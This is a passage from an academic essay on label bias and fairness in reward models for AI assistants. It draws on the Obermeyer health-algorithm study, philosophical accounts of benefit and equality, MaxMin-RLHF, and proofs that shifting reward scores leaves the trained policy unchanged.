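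The study also did not estimate how much any patient gained from the programme. It replaced cost with illness, which is a better measure of need, but the sickest patients may not gain the most. Even the count of illnesses is a proxy label, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) makes this point about a survey that records whether people have been diagnosed with diabetes, not whether they have the disease. If Black patients see doctors less often when they are ill, the count of 4.8 conditions is too low and the real gap was larger.

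The study supports the conclusion that a developer can remove much of a bias by finding a label closer to what matters, even an imperfect one. This is slightly weaker than concluding that developers should measure benefit itself. Obermeyer and colleagues add that removing the bias didn't require any new statistical technique for fairness. That challenges methods such as FaRM and FARO, which change how a developer fits a reward model without looking for a better label.

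### A true value plus an error

Two members of the same team, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), later described the problem in general terms in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They argue that algorithms trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. One reason is that developers usually test a model on records held back from training, which contain the same faulty label.

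A simple model shows how the bias arises. Let $Y^*$ be a patient's true need, $Y$ the recorded label, and $G$ the patient's group. The label is the true need plus an error $e$, whose mean depends on the group:

$$Y = Y^* + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e \mid G=g] = b_g$$

Suppose that a score $s$ predicts the label correctly on average in each group, and that the mean error is the same at every score. Subtracting the error gives the average need of patients with that score:

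$$\mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid s,\, G=g] = s - b_g$$

If $b_g$ is the same in every group, people with equal scores have equal needs on average. The error may be large, but it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. If $b_g$ differs between groups, the average needs of people with equal scores differ by exactly the difference in $b_g$.

For example, suppose need is the cost of all the care a patient ought to get. Patients in group A get all of it, so $b_A = 0$. Patients in group B face obstacles and get $1,800 less care than they need, so $b_B = -1{,}800$. The programme accepts anyone with a score of at least $10,000.

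| Patient | True need | Score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, group A | $10,500 | $10,500 | yes |
| Ben, group B | $11,000 | $9,200 | no |
| Bea, group B | $11,800 | $10,000 | yes |

Ben needs more care than Ann but misses out. The developer could fix this by adding $1,800 to every score in group B. The scores would then match need, but an auditor who saw only recorded costs would find that people in group B cost $1,800 less than their scores predicted, and would report a new bias. When $b_A$ and $b_B$ differ, no score can be calibrated to both the label and the true need, so the developer has to choose one, and the score will fail an audit against the other.

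A model can absorb this error without being told anyone's group, provided its other inputs help predict group. The health algorithm used past costs, which were already lower for Black patients with the same illnesses. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by corrupting the labels of disadvantaged groups in seven datasets. The corruption did the most damage where the other inputs were almost enough to identify a person's group. In two datasets where the inputs predicted race poorly, even the maximum corruption produced no statistically significant increase in unfairness.

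### The wrong quantity and the badly measured one

Label bias occurs when the mismatch between a label and the quantity that matters differs between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) sort it by cause in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*. A *construct gap* occurs when developers record the wrong quantity, such as cost instead of medical need, or a student's grades instead of success at university. *Label measurement bias* occurs when they record the right quantity but measure it less accurately for one group. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

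The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better oximeter would fix the oxygen readings, but more accurate billing would not improve the health-risk score, because the bills were already correct.

*Human labelling bias* occurs when people supply the labels and their judgements systematically disfavour a group. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky cite research finding that raters were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. This bias can occur together with a construct gap. For example, a company that uses promotions to measure skill records something other than skill, along with its managers' prejudices.

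They also give a formal definition, in which a label is biased if it matches the true value more often in one group than in another. This definition misses errors that are equally common in both groups but go in opposite directions. Suppose 10% of the labels in group A are wrongly positive and 10% of those in group B are wrongly negative. The label is right 90% of the time in both groups, so it counts as unbiased, even though every error helps A or hurts B. Comparing the mean errors, $b_A$ and $b_B$, would reveal the problem.

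Label bias also differs from bias in who gets into the data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers police who search one group on weaker suspicion than another, and an algorithm that learns to predict whether a search will find contraband. Because the police searched more innocent people in the disfavoured group, the algorithm can rate that group as less risky, which reverses the original bias. An algorithm trained instead to predict the officer's decision to search reproduces the officer's bias. Reward models are similar to this second algorithm because they also learn to predict people's decisions.

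### Why more data can make matters worse

Collecting more data reduces random error but not a bias in the label. Suppose a developer estimates the average need of group B from its recorded costs, and individual costs have a standard deviation of $6,000. The estimate has a standard error of $600 with 100 records and $60 with 10,000. In both cases it centres on a figure $1,800 too low, so the larger sample would make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

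More records from group B can also make the model itself worse. A model with few such records may treat people in group B much like everyone else. With more, it can learn that they tend to have lower labels, and it will then reproduce the error in those labels more closely.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky showed this in an experiment with American census data, which records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. The researchers supposed that a developer was using income as a proxy for something like skill, and simulated a "true" label in which women did as well as men. They then trained a model on the recorded incomes, adding examples with a method designed to improve fairness. The model predicted the recorded label more accurately for women than for men, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But it predicted the simulated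 true label less accurately for women, and that gap widened, so the fairness method had misidentified the disadvantaged group.

An experiment on offensive tweets gave similar results. The researchers deliberately made both set-ups severe. They invented the true label in the census experiment, and for each tweet they used the judgement of the most biased rater. The experiments show that more data can increase unfairness, but not that it usually does.

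Ceccon and colleagues compared missing data with bad labels more systematically. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often a model correctly identified positive cases. In the census data, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.21, and so did keeping the women but changing a fifth of their positive labels to negative. Changing all of their positive labels raised it to 0.55. Across the other datasets, leaving a group out usually had little effect, while corrupting its labels often had a large one.

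They also suggest that a group may be better off missing from the training data than present with slightly biased labels. The evidence is weak. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

Giving a model more information about each person can also backfire. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that developers should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome. Distance from a clinic could be such an input. People who live far away might be sicker than others with similar records but spend less because they make fewer visits. Including distance would then improve predictions of cost but worsen predictions of need.

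### From medical bills to ratings

The same argument applies to reward models, with a judge's rating in place of cost and the user's benefit in place of need. Like bills, ratings are easy to collect, come as tidy records, and usually bear some relation to what matters. A reward model can predict ratings accurately for every group and still be wrong about benefit by different amounts for different groups.

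If this is right, an equal agreement rate is like equal cost at a given score. It shows only that the reward model has learned its label equally well for each group. The test comparisons can't reveal a bias in the label, because they are ratings too. Better predictions of cost would not have helped Ben, and similarly, training the reward model to agree equally with every group could even strengthen the bias. Recruiting more judges from a neglected group would leave the same problem if those judges also rate advice before anyone has tried it. Developers need some outside information about benefit to detect the bias, although statistical tests can help show when a label is wrong.

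A larger reward model might also detect more of the features that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn about. For example, a confident tone could raise an answer's ratings but lead users to worse decisions than an otherwise similar answer that sounded less confident. A model that detects the tone more reliably would then predict ratings more accurately but benefit less accurately.

Unlike a hospital bill, however, which is a by-product of treatment, a rating is a person's considered opinion about which response is better. When the judge belongs to the group, that opinion is evidence of what its members want, and they often know more about their circumstances than a developer does. Replacing their ratings with someone else's measure of benefit could introduce a new bias. The analogy is therefore strongest where judges can't foresee the outcome, as with the shopper who believed the chatbot about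 the television, or where outsiders judge on a group's behalf.

The evidence for the analogy is also incomplete. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on work with dozens of organizations to report that biased algorithms are in use throughout American health care, so the original case was not isolated. But those algorithms make predictions about patients. The research on offensive tweets is closer to reward modeling, because people judged pieces of text and their errors depended on the writer's dialect. Liang and colleagues found that ratings can diverge from what shoppers gain, but this would be label bias only if the divergence differed between groups.

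### Ranking people and ranking responses

The health-risk score ranked people against one another for a limited number of places. A reward model usually ranks possible responses to the same person, so an error that is serious in a hospital may be harmless in an assistant. For a prompt $x$ from a user in group $g$, the score of response $y$ can be written as

$$r(x,y) = u_g(x,y) + b_g + c_g(x,y)$$

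where $u_g$ is the benefit to the user, in the same units as the score, $b_g$ is an error that is the same for every response, and $c_g$ is an error that depends on the response. The $1,800 shortfall in the hospital example was an error of the $b_g$ kind. In a comparison between two responses to one prompt, $b_g$ cancels out, and a later proof shows that such shifts leave the trained assistant unchanged.

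Suppose a user in group B has fallen behind on a loan. One response explains how to negotiate a repayment plan, and another advises waiting for the lender to get in touch.

| | Repayment plan | Waiting | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | 3 | 1 | repayment plan |
| Score with 5 points taken off both responses | −2 | −4 | repayment plan |
| Score with 3 points added to waiting only | 3 | 4 | waiting |

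A shift of 5 points does no harm, but an error of 3 points in one response's score reverses the ranking, so the assistant would learn to give the worse advice.

This kind of error can differ between groups even when the scores do not. Perhaps the judges pictured a patient lender, which is what people in group A usually have, and waiting really is worth 4 points to them. People in group B have lenders who add charges every week. The reward model gives everyone the same two scores, which are accurate for group A but not for group B. This can happen even if the prompt doesn't reveal the user's group, because the groups differ in how much the advice is worth to them.

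Random mistakes by judges can matter too, which makes the reward model more fragile than the health-risk score in one respect. Random errors in recorded costs average out with enough data, but random errors in comparisons do not, because the Bradley-Terry model turns inconsistent choices into small differences in score. Suppose judges pick the more beneficial response 90% of the time for group A's prompts but, because they know less about the subject, only 60% of the time for group B's. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it learns to score the better response 2.2 points higher in group A and 0.4 points higher in group B. With $\beta = 1$, and two responses that were equally likely before training, the assistant would give the better one to 90% of users in group A and 60% in group B.

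This case is like the pulse oximeter, which measures the right thing but measures it less well for one group. The harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-n selection between the two responses, a lead of 0.4 points works as well as a lead of 2.2, so both groups get the better response.

Even an error that shifts all of a group's scores by the same amount does harm when a developer compares scores across prompts. A developer who filters training data might keep only conversations that score at least 5. If the reward model takes 2 points off everything from group B, a conversation from that group that deserves 6 gets 4 and is dropped, while one from group A that deserves 5 is kept. Places in the training data are then limited, like places in the hospital's programme. The same would be true if a company used scores to decide which users' questions go to a human expert.

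Outside such uses, an assistant, unlike the hospital, has no fixed number of places to hand out. The hospital can admit Ben to a full programme only if someone else leaves. But a developer can correct the loan advice for group B while group A keeps getting the advice that suits them, as long as the assistant can find out which kind of lender a user has.

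## What benefit is, and whether to equalize it or raise it

Few people would dispute that patients in the hospital case are better off with fewer flare-ups of illness, but what an assistant should improve is less obvious. A chatbot can please its users, save them money or teach them something, and it may benefit different groups in different ways. Sen (1979) posed the general problem in *Equality of What?*, a lecture on moral philosophy. People who agree that equality matters still have to decide what should be equal.

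### Four accounts of benefit

On one account, people benefit when they get what they want, and on another, when they feel better. Economists call both "utility". A third account measures benefit by resources, such as money, information and opportunities. Sen proposed a fourth, which measures it by what people become able to do, such as moving about, feeding themselves or taking part in the life of their community. He called these abilities basic capabilities.

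Suppose a school gives all its students the same chatbot as a mathematics tutor. Weak students mostly ask for answers, which the tutor provides along with warm encouragement. Strong students ask for hints and solve the problems themselves. The invented figures below compare a term with the tutor to a term without it.

| Account | Measure | Weak students | Strong students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | Extra assignments that went as the student wished, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
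| Felt well-being | Rise in enjoyment of mathematics, out of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Resources | Extra hours of tutoring | 20 | 20 |
| Capability | Extra problems solved unaided, in a test of 40 | 1 | 8 |

The tutor is better for weak students on the top two measures, equally good for both groups on the third, and much better for strong students on the last. The choice of tutor can also depend on which account of benefit is used. A stricter tutor that gave everybody hints would probably please the weak students less but teach them more. Ratings at the end of each session would mostly reflect the top two rows, so a school that relied on those ratings would keep its current tutor.

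Sen objects to utility as a measure of benefit because people adjust to their circumstances. A cheerful disabled man with low expectations may be as happy as anyone else, but he still needs help to get around. Similarly, students who expect little of themselves may be very happy with a tutor that teaches them nothing.

He objected to measuring resources because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. He was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who measured advantage by "primary goods" such as income, rights and opportunities. In the heating-grant example, likewise, the same answer was worth more to the group that knew how to deal with forms.

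Measuring benefit by capabilities has problems too. Sen concedes that it is hard to combine several capabilities into one index, and that the weights will depend on the culture. The measure can also conflict with what people reasonably want, since someone who asks for a translation of a letter may not want to learn the language. It seems right to judge a school tutor by what students can do afterwards, and a translator by whether users got what they asked for. Often a developer need not choose between measures because they agree. A person who receives a heating grant, for example, has more money, a warmer home and what they wanted. The choice matters most in uses like tutoring and companionship, where an assistant can please people while leaving them less capable.

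Two philosophers replied to Sen by asking how much of a disadvantage people had chosen. Richard Arneson argued for equal opportunity for welfare, so that inequality resulting from people's own choices would not count. G. A. Cohen wanted to remove all involuntary disadvantage, not only in welfare. In the heating-grant example, 70 of the 100 people in group B never claimed. On these views, those who found the form too difficult to complete have a complaint, but those who understood the answer and decided not to bother do not. A developer would have to find out why people failed to benefit, which is harder than finding out whether they did. It is also hard to tell these two groups apart, because the ability to make an effort may itself be a matter of luck, as Parfit (1995) points out in *Equality or Priority?*.

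### Equal gains or equal outcomes

Benefit is how much better users do with the assistant than without it, so equal benefit does not produce equal outcomes when groups start at different levels. If strong students would have scored 60 without the tutor and weak students 40, a gain of 10 points each takes them to 70 and 50. Equal scores would require unequal benefit, with the weak students gaining 20 points more than the strong ones.

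Sen notes that final levels are observable, whereas a gain depends on what would have happened otherwise. A school can see its students' final scores, but it needs a comparison group to know what the tutor added. However, a gap in final scores has many causes unrelated to the tutor.

Which of the two to equalize depends partly on why inequality is objectionable. Parfit distinguishes *telic* egalitarians, who think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, from *deontic* egalitarians, who object to the unjust way people bring inequality about. He imagines that we are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. Telic egalitarians have a reason to redistribute the goods, but deontic egalitarians may not, because nobody treated anyone unfairly.

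The developer did not cause the 20-point gap that existed before the tutor arrived, but it is responsible for any widening of that gap. The demand that an assistant benefit its users equally therefore fits the deontic view better. A government that bought the tutor to close the gap would have reason to look at final scores instead.

Equal treatment may neither equalize benefit nor raise it. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives a simple case in which an employer hires the same share of two groups, one of which started worse off. That group remains worse off, and only unequal hiring would close the gap. Kasy also proves that an employer who hires almost exactly the profitable workers nearly satisfies several standard measures of fairness, including equalized odds. He concludes that those measures mainly reflect the employer's interests. Similarly, a reward model that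 predicted every rating correctly would have equal agreement rates across groups.

### Raising benefit without equalizing it

The third position drops the demand for equality, and its simplest version maximizes the sum of benefits. Sen objects that this can favour people who are already ahead. If one person gets half as much utility as another from any given income, maximizing the sum means giving that person less income as well. Similarly, if a month of engineering would raise strong students' scores by 8 points and weak students' by 1, a developer who cared only about the sum would spend the month on the strong students.

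Parfit describes an alternative to valuing equality, the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, help for badly off people is urgent because of how they are faring, and would be just as urgent if everyone else were equally badly off.

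*Maximin* goes further and considers only the worst-off. If $b_g$ is how well off the members of group $g$ are and $n_g$ is how many there are, the three rules maximize

$$\text{sum: } \sum_g n_g\,b_g \qquad\quad \text{priority: } \sum_g n_g\,v(b_g) \qquad\quad \text{maximin: } \min_g b_g$$

Here $v$ is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. With the square root, going from 1 to 4 counts as much as going from 4 to 9.

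Suppose a developer can release one of four versions of an assistant. The two groups of users are the same size, and both would be at 0 without the assistant, so each group's gain equals its final level. The best figure for each rule is in bold.

| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap (equality) | Lower figure (maximin) | Sum of square roots (priority) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 4 | **0** | 4 | 4.00 | 8 |
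| X | 9 | 6 | 3 | **6** | 5.45 | 15 |
| Y | 16 | 5 | 11 | 5 | **6.24** | 21 |
| Z | 25 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 6.00 | **26** |

Each rule leads to a different version. Version W has no gap, but both groups would be better off with X or Y. Most egalitarians also care about total benefit and would not choose W. If they subtract some multiple of the gap from the total, W scores highest only when that multiple is greater than 2.3.

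Priority is the most flexible of the rules, which is also its weakness. A function that levels off much faster than the square root, such as $-1/b^2$, would favour X over Y, and Parfit accepts that only judgement can settle how much priority to give. Maximin avoids that question by counting only the position of the worst-off. Sen points out that it ranks the pair (3, 2) above (10, 1) just as it ranks it above (4, 1), because the ranking does not depend on how much the better-off person loses. Nor does it depend on how many people lose, so a tiny gain for the worst-off outweighs any loss to a billion others, provided they remain better off.

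All these rules become cruder when applied to group averages. Some members of group A may be worse off than anyone in group B, and a developer who looks only at averages will miss them. Parfit's view concerns individuals, and Kasy recommends looking at the distribution of welfare within groups as well as between them.

### Levelling down

A developer who replaced X with W would be levelling down, and FaRM's loss of accuracy may be a milder case. Parfit used such cases to object to valuing equality for its own sake. If inequality is bad in itself, then the world would be in one way better if all sighted people went blind, even though this would help no blind person, and many people find that conclusion absurd.

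The objection is that there would be nothing good about blinding people. Telic egalitarians already agree that it would be wrong overall, because they value other things besides equality, but that does not answer the objection. The Priority View avoids the objection, and so can deontic egalitarians, since they may hold that there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps the worse-off.

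Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that the objection rests on a hidden premise, which he calls the Slogan: an outcome can be worse in some respect only if it is worse for somebody. He thinks the Slogan is false, and gives the example of an afterlife in which saints do well and sinners do badly, as they deserve. If the sinners' lives improved until they fared better than the saints, whose own lives stayed the same, the outcome would be worse for nobody but less just. If an outcome can be worse in respect of justice without being worse for anyone, the same could be true of equality. Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which only some people are, because he thinks equality matters to some extent, though it is not all that matters.

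He adds an argument, which he credits to Ingmar Persson, that the Priority View is in a similar position. That view implies that giving a benefit to a worse-off person produces a better outcome than giving an equal benefit to someone better off. The total gain is the same in both cases, so this judgement also depends on something besides how much people gain.

In a later reply, Parfit (2012) insisted that a moral theory must be plausible in its claims about which facts can make an outcome better, as well as in its overall verdicts. Temkin's case against the Slogan seems strong, but it removes only one argument against equality. Someone can reject the Slogan and still see nothing good in everyone being blind.

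This dispute makes little difference to a developer, because neither side would recommend W over X. A more practical reason to care about equality is that one group's gain can be another's loss. Suppose an assistant improves everyone's job applications, but improves group A's more. If the number of jobs is fixed, some people in group B will miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, even though their applications are better. A narrower gap would then leave group B better off. Maximin and priority both take account of this, as long as the developer measures benefit by who gets the jobs and not by the quality of the applications.

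### When parity leaves every group worse off

Levelling down also happens outside philosophy. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that common fairness constraints can harm people in every group, including those they are meant to protect. Its main example is diabetes screening. Earlier research suggested that patients generally benefit from a test if their risk is above 1.5%, and that below this level drawbacks such as time off work outweigh the benefit. The researchers used survey data to estimate the risk of about 18,000 Americans and tried three constraints.

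| Constraint | Effect on Asian patients | Effect on white patients |
|---|---|---|
| The model may not use race | Nearly 14% miss a test that would benefit them | About 9% get a test that costs them more than it helps |
| Equal screening rates | Nobody with a risk between 1.5% and about 2.5% gets a test | People with a risk between about 1% and 1.5% get a needless test |
| Equal shares of diabetics missed | Nobody with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% gets a test | People with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% get a needless test |

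The groups differ in risk, with 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients above the 1.5% threshold, so the best policy screens them at different rates. Forcing the rates to be equal moves both groups away from what is best for them. An assistant that had to recommend a test equally often to every group would do the same harm. The study inferred benefit from the threshold and did not follow any patients, but the argument holds as long as testing helps above some threshold. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there can be reasons to leave race out anyway, such as a worry that including it encourages belief in innate racial differences.

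Everyone who needs a diabetes test can have one, but parity looks better when resources are limited. The researchers also simulated a city that pays for rides to court so that fewer people go to jail for missing a hearing. The city has 5,000 Black and 5,000 white defendants, and the Black defendants tend to live further away, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget as efficiently as possible keeps 730 people out of jail, 510 white and 220 Black. Giving each group half the rides keeps out 710, or 355 from each group. That is 20 fewer people in total, but it is also the best option under maximin. When the researchers put five such options to 144 Americans, the even split was the most popular, and only 19% chose the most efficient option. So the case against parity is strong when parity wastes benefit, but much weaker when it moves benefit from one group to another with a small loss overall.

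Economists have proposed keeping concern for equality out of the predictive model altogether. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, consider a planner who has a limited number of places, such as jobs, and wants to maximize

$$\sum_{g,w}\psi_g\,\theta^*(g,w)\,t(g,w)\,P(g,w)$$

$\theta^*(g,w)$ is the average of the outcome the planner cares about, such as productivity, among people in group $g$ with characteristics $w$. $P(g,w)$ is their share of the population, $t(g,w)$ is the probability that they get a place, and $\psi_g$ is the weight the planner puts on their group. The paper proves that the weights do not affect how the planner should train the model. She should make its predictions as accurate as possible, using every informative characteristic, and then set a different threshold for each group. If the disadvantaged group has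 a weight of 1.25 and the other group a weight of 1, a predicted outcome of 0.64 in the disadvantaged group counts as much as 0.80 in the other.

The result holds even if the recorded outcome is biased, because the planner can correct the predictions afterwards. In the hospital case, she could keep predicting cost and then adjust for hospitals spending less on Black patients. But she has to know how large the error is and whom it affects, and the hospitals that used the algorithm did not. The result also requires predicting and deciding to be separate steps. A reward model's scores shape the assistant during training, and there is no threshold to adjust afterwards. The nearest equivalent would be to train an accurate reward model for each group and put the weights in the assistant's training objective.

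Even then, the weights matter only if benefiting one group more means benefiting another less. In the earlier loan example, waiting is the better advice only for group A, whose lenders are patient. Suppose group A makes up 80% of users. The table shows the benefit to each group.

| What the assistant does | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone to wait | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
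| Advises everyone to negotiate | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Asks about the lender, then advises | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

If the assistant must give everyone the same advice, the sum favours waiting and maximin favours negotiating. If it can ask a question first, the sum and priority both favour asking. Maximin doesn't rule this out, since group B gets 3 either way. Only someone who cared solely about the gap would oppose asking. The rules therefore conflict most when an assistant can't tell its users apart, or when a developer has to decide whose problems to work on.

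### Applying maximin to learned rewards

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, designed a training method for a single assistant that has to serve groups with different preferences. It begins by sorting the people who judged responses into groups. Each person joins the group whose reward model best explains their choices, each reward model then trains on its own members' choices, and the two steps repeat until the groups settle. The assistant then trains on this objective:

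$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the assistant to raise that group's score.

The researchers first showed why an ordinary reward model is a problem for minorities. They had GPT-4 act as judges with two opposing sets of preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the second group was outnumbered ten to one, the model's accuracy for that group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

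They then compared the finished assistants with the model they had started from, again using GPT-4 as the judge. The table averages the results across three pairs of groups, with group B as the smaller group in each pair.

| Training method | Wins by group A's standards | Wins by group B's standards |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
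| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Group B did far better with MaxMin-RLHF and group A lost nothing, so there is no sign of levelling down. But the data for MaxMin-RLHF came from groups of equal size, which makes the middle row the fairer comparison. Most of group B's improvement over the top row came from balancing the data. The remaining 4 points could be chance, since each test used only 50 prompts. Training several reward models also takes a lot of compute, and balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, according to *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less demanding alternative.

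Maximin is a rule about how well off people are, but MaxMin-RLHF applies it to reward-model scores. Errors in the scores affect both which group the algorithm prioritizes and what it trains the assistant to do. Suppose the assistant's true benefit is 6 for group A and 3 for group B, but group B's reward model overstates its benefit by 4 points. The algorithm compares 6 with 7, treats group A as worse off, and trains the assistant to please group A, which already benefits more. If group B later has the lower score, the algorithm will train the assistant on the same faulty reward model and may reinforce whatever that model overrates.

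An error that adds the same amount to all of a group's scores doesn't affect how a reward model ranks responses to one prompt, but it can change which group the algorithm helps. Sen's argument about expensive tastes was that maximin applied to utility would lavish champagne and caviar on people who are hard to please. Similarly, a group whose reward model gives low scores to everything would get most of the training, whether or not its members were badly off.

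## Whether scores can be compared across groups

A group can have a low mean score because the assistant answers its questions badly, or only because the reward model gives low scores to any answer to those questions. We can't tell which from a reward model trained on comparisons. To see why, it helps to distinguish the *level* of a prompt's scores, meaning how high they are overall, from their *scale*, meaning how far apart they are. Scores of 2 and 1 have a higher level than scores of −1 and −2, but the same scale.

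### Why the level is arbitrary

Suppose a developer adds the same amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, where the amount can differ between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the best policy.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and the added amounts cancel:

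$$\big[r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

However many comparisons a developer collects, they will fit both versions of the reward model equally well.

For the policy, take a single prompt and write out in full the formula for the trained policy given earlier:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

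The training objective for that prompt can then be rearranged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence on the right is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels and $\pi^*$ stays the same.

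There is also a shorter argument. Adding $c(x)$ to the score of every reply to $x$ raises the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. This also covers a real language model, which may be unable to reach $\pi^*$ exactly.

In the following example, each group has one prompt with two responses. The responses are equally likely before training, and $\beta=1$.

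| | Group A | Group B | Group B, with 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two responses | 2 and 1 | −1 and −2 | 2 and 1 |
| Mean score | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss if the judge preferred the first | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| $e^{\text{score}}$ | 7.39 and 2.72 | 0.37 and 0.14 | 7.39 and 2.72 |
| First response after training | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Adding 3 to group B's scores closes the gap between the means and leaves the assistant exactly as it was.

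In practice the level is not random. Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of the prompt and response. A feature of the prompt alone, such as being about physics, is the same for both responses in a comparison, so the data cannot correct its weight. Features such as length differ between responses, and a weight learned on one topic will affect scores on others. This may be why most of the reward models that Song and colleagues tested gave high average scores to mostly the same academic fields. But the training data do not show whether those averages are right.

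### Equal mean scores again

When groups ask different questions, $c(x)$ can differ between them, so a developer can create or remove any gap in mean scores without altering the assistant. Song and colleagues' benchmark is vulnerable to this because it uses only prompts that they treat as unique to one group. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects shifted their scores to average zero for each prompt, which makes training less noisy. On the same data, a reward model shifted this way would show no gap in mean scores between groups, whatever its biases.

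Song and colleagues divided the largest gap by the mean score to allow for reward models' different scales. This works for scale, since doubling every score doubles both numbers, but because of the dependence on the zero point noted earlier, the result can take almost any value. Here is what happens when a developer subtracts a constant from every score of an invented reward model:

| Subtracted from every score | Group means | Gap | Gap divided by mean |
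|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 7 | 1 | 13% |
| 7 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 200% |
| 7.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | undefined |
| 9 | −1 and −2 | 1 | −67% |

All four versions would train the same assistant. One of the eight models in the benchmark has a result of −112%, which is possible only because its average score was negative. The F-statistic avoids this problem, but a developer could still bring it close to zero by raising the scores for every prompt in the low-scoring fields, again without changing the assistant.

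The same problem affects tests with paired prompts, such as those of Demir and colleagues. A reward model that gives every response 1 point less when the prompt mentions a woman will train the same assistant as a model without that penalty. The bias matters for training if it changes the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. For example, advice to ask for a pay rise might score 2 points higher than advice to wait when the prompt mentions a man, but only 0.5 points higher when it mentions a woman. An auditor can find this by scoring both responses under both prompts and comparing the differences.

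A developer who wants to compare groups could measure each score relative to a reference response to the same prompt, such as the starting model's answer. This cancels the arbitrary $c(x)$, which is the same for every response to a prompt. Each group's average difference from the reference still depends on the scale of the scores.

### Why scale matters

Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, so a developer can undo it by doubling $\beta$. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) similarly notes that, as the penalty varies, linear reward functions that differ only in scale lead to the same set of policies. But a single $\beta$ cannot correct a scale that differs between groups.

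Inconsistent judges, as seen earlier, can cause such differences. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a derivation shows that the noise in people's choices divides the difference in scores. Let $\Delta u$ be how much better one response really is, and $k_g$ how consistent group $g$'s judges are. They choose the better response with probability $\sigma(k_g\,\Delta u)$. A reward model that can tell the groups' prompts apart learns a lead of $k_g\,\Delta u$, and training then multiplies the odds of the better response by

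$$e^{\,k_g\,\Delta u/\beta}$$

Halving the judges' consistency therefore has the same effect on a group as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

Suppose the better response really is 2 points better in both groups, but $k$ is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The reward model learns a score gap of 2 in group A and 0.5 in group B. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7.4 in group A and 1.6 in group B. The table shows how often each group gets the better response under different penalties, if both groups start at 50%.

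| $\beta$ | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.0% | 51.2% | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 25.8 points |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

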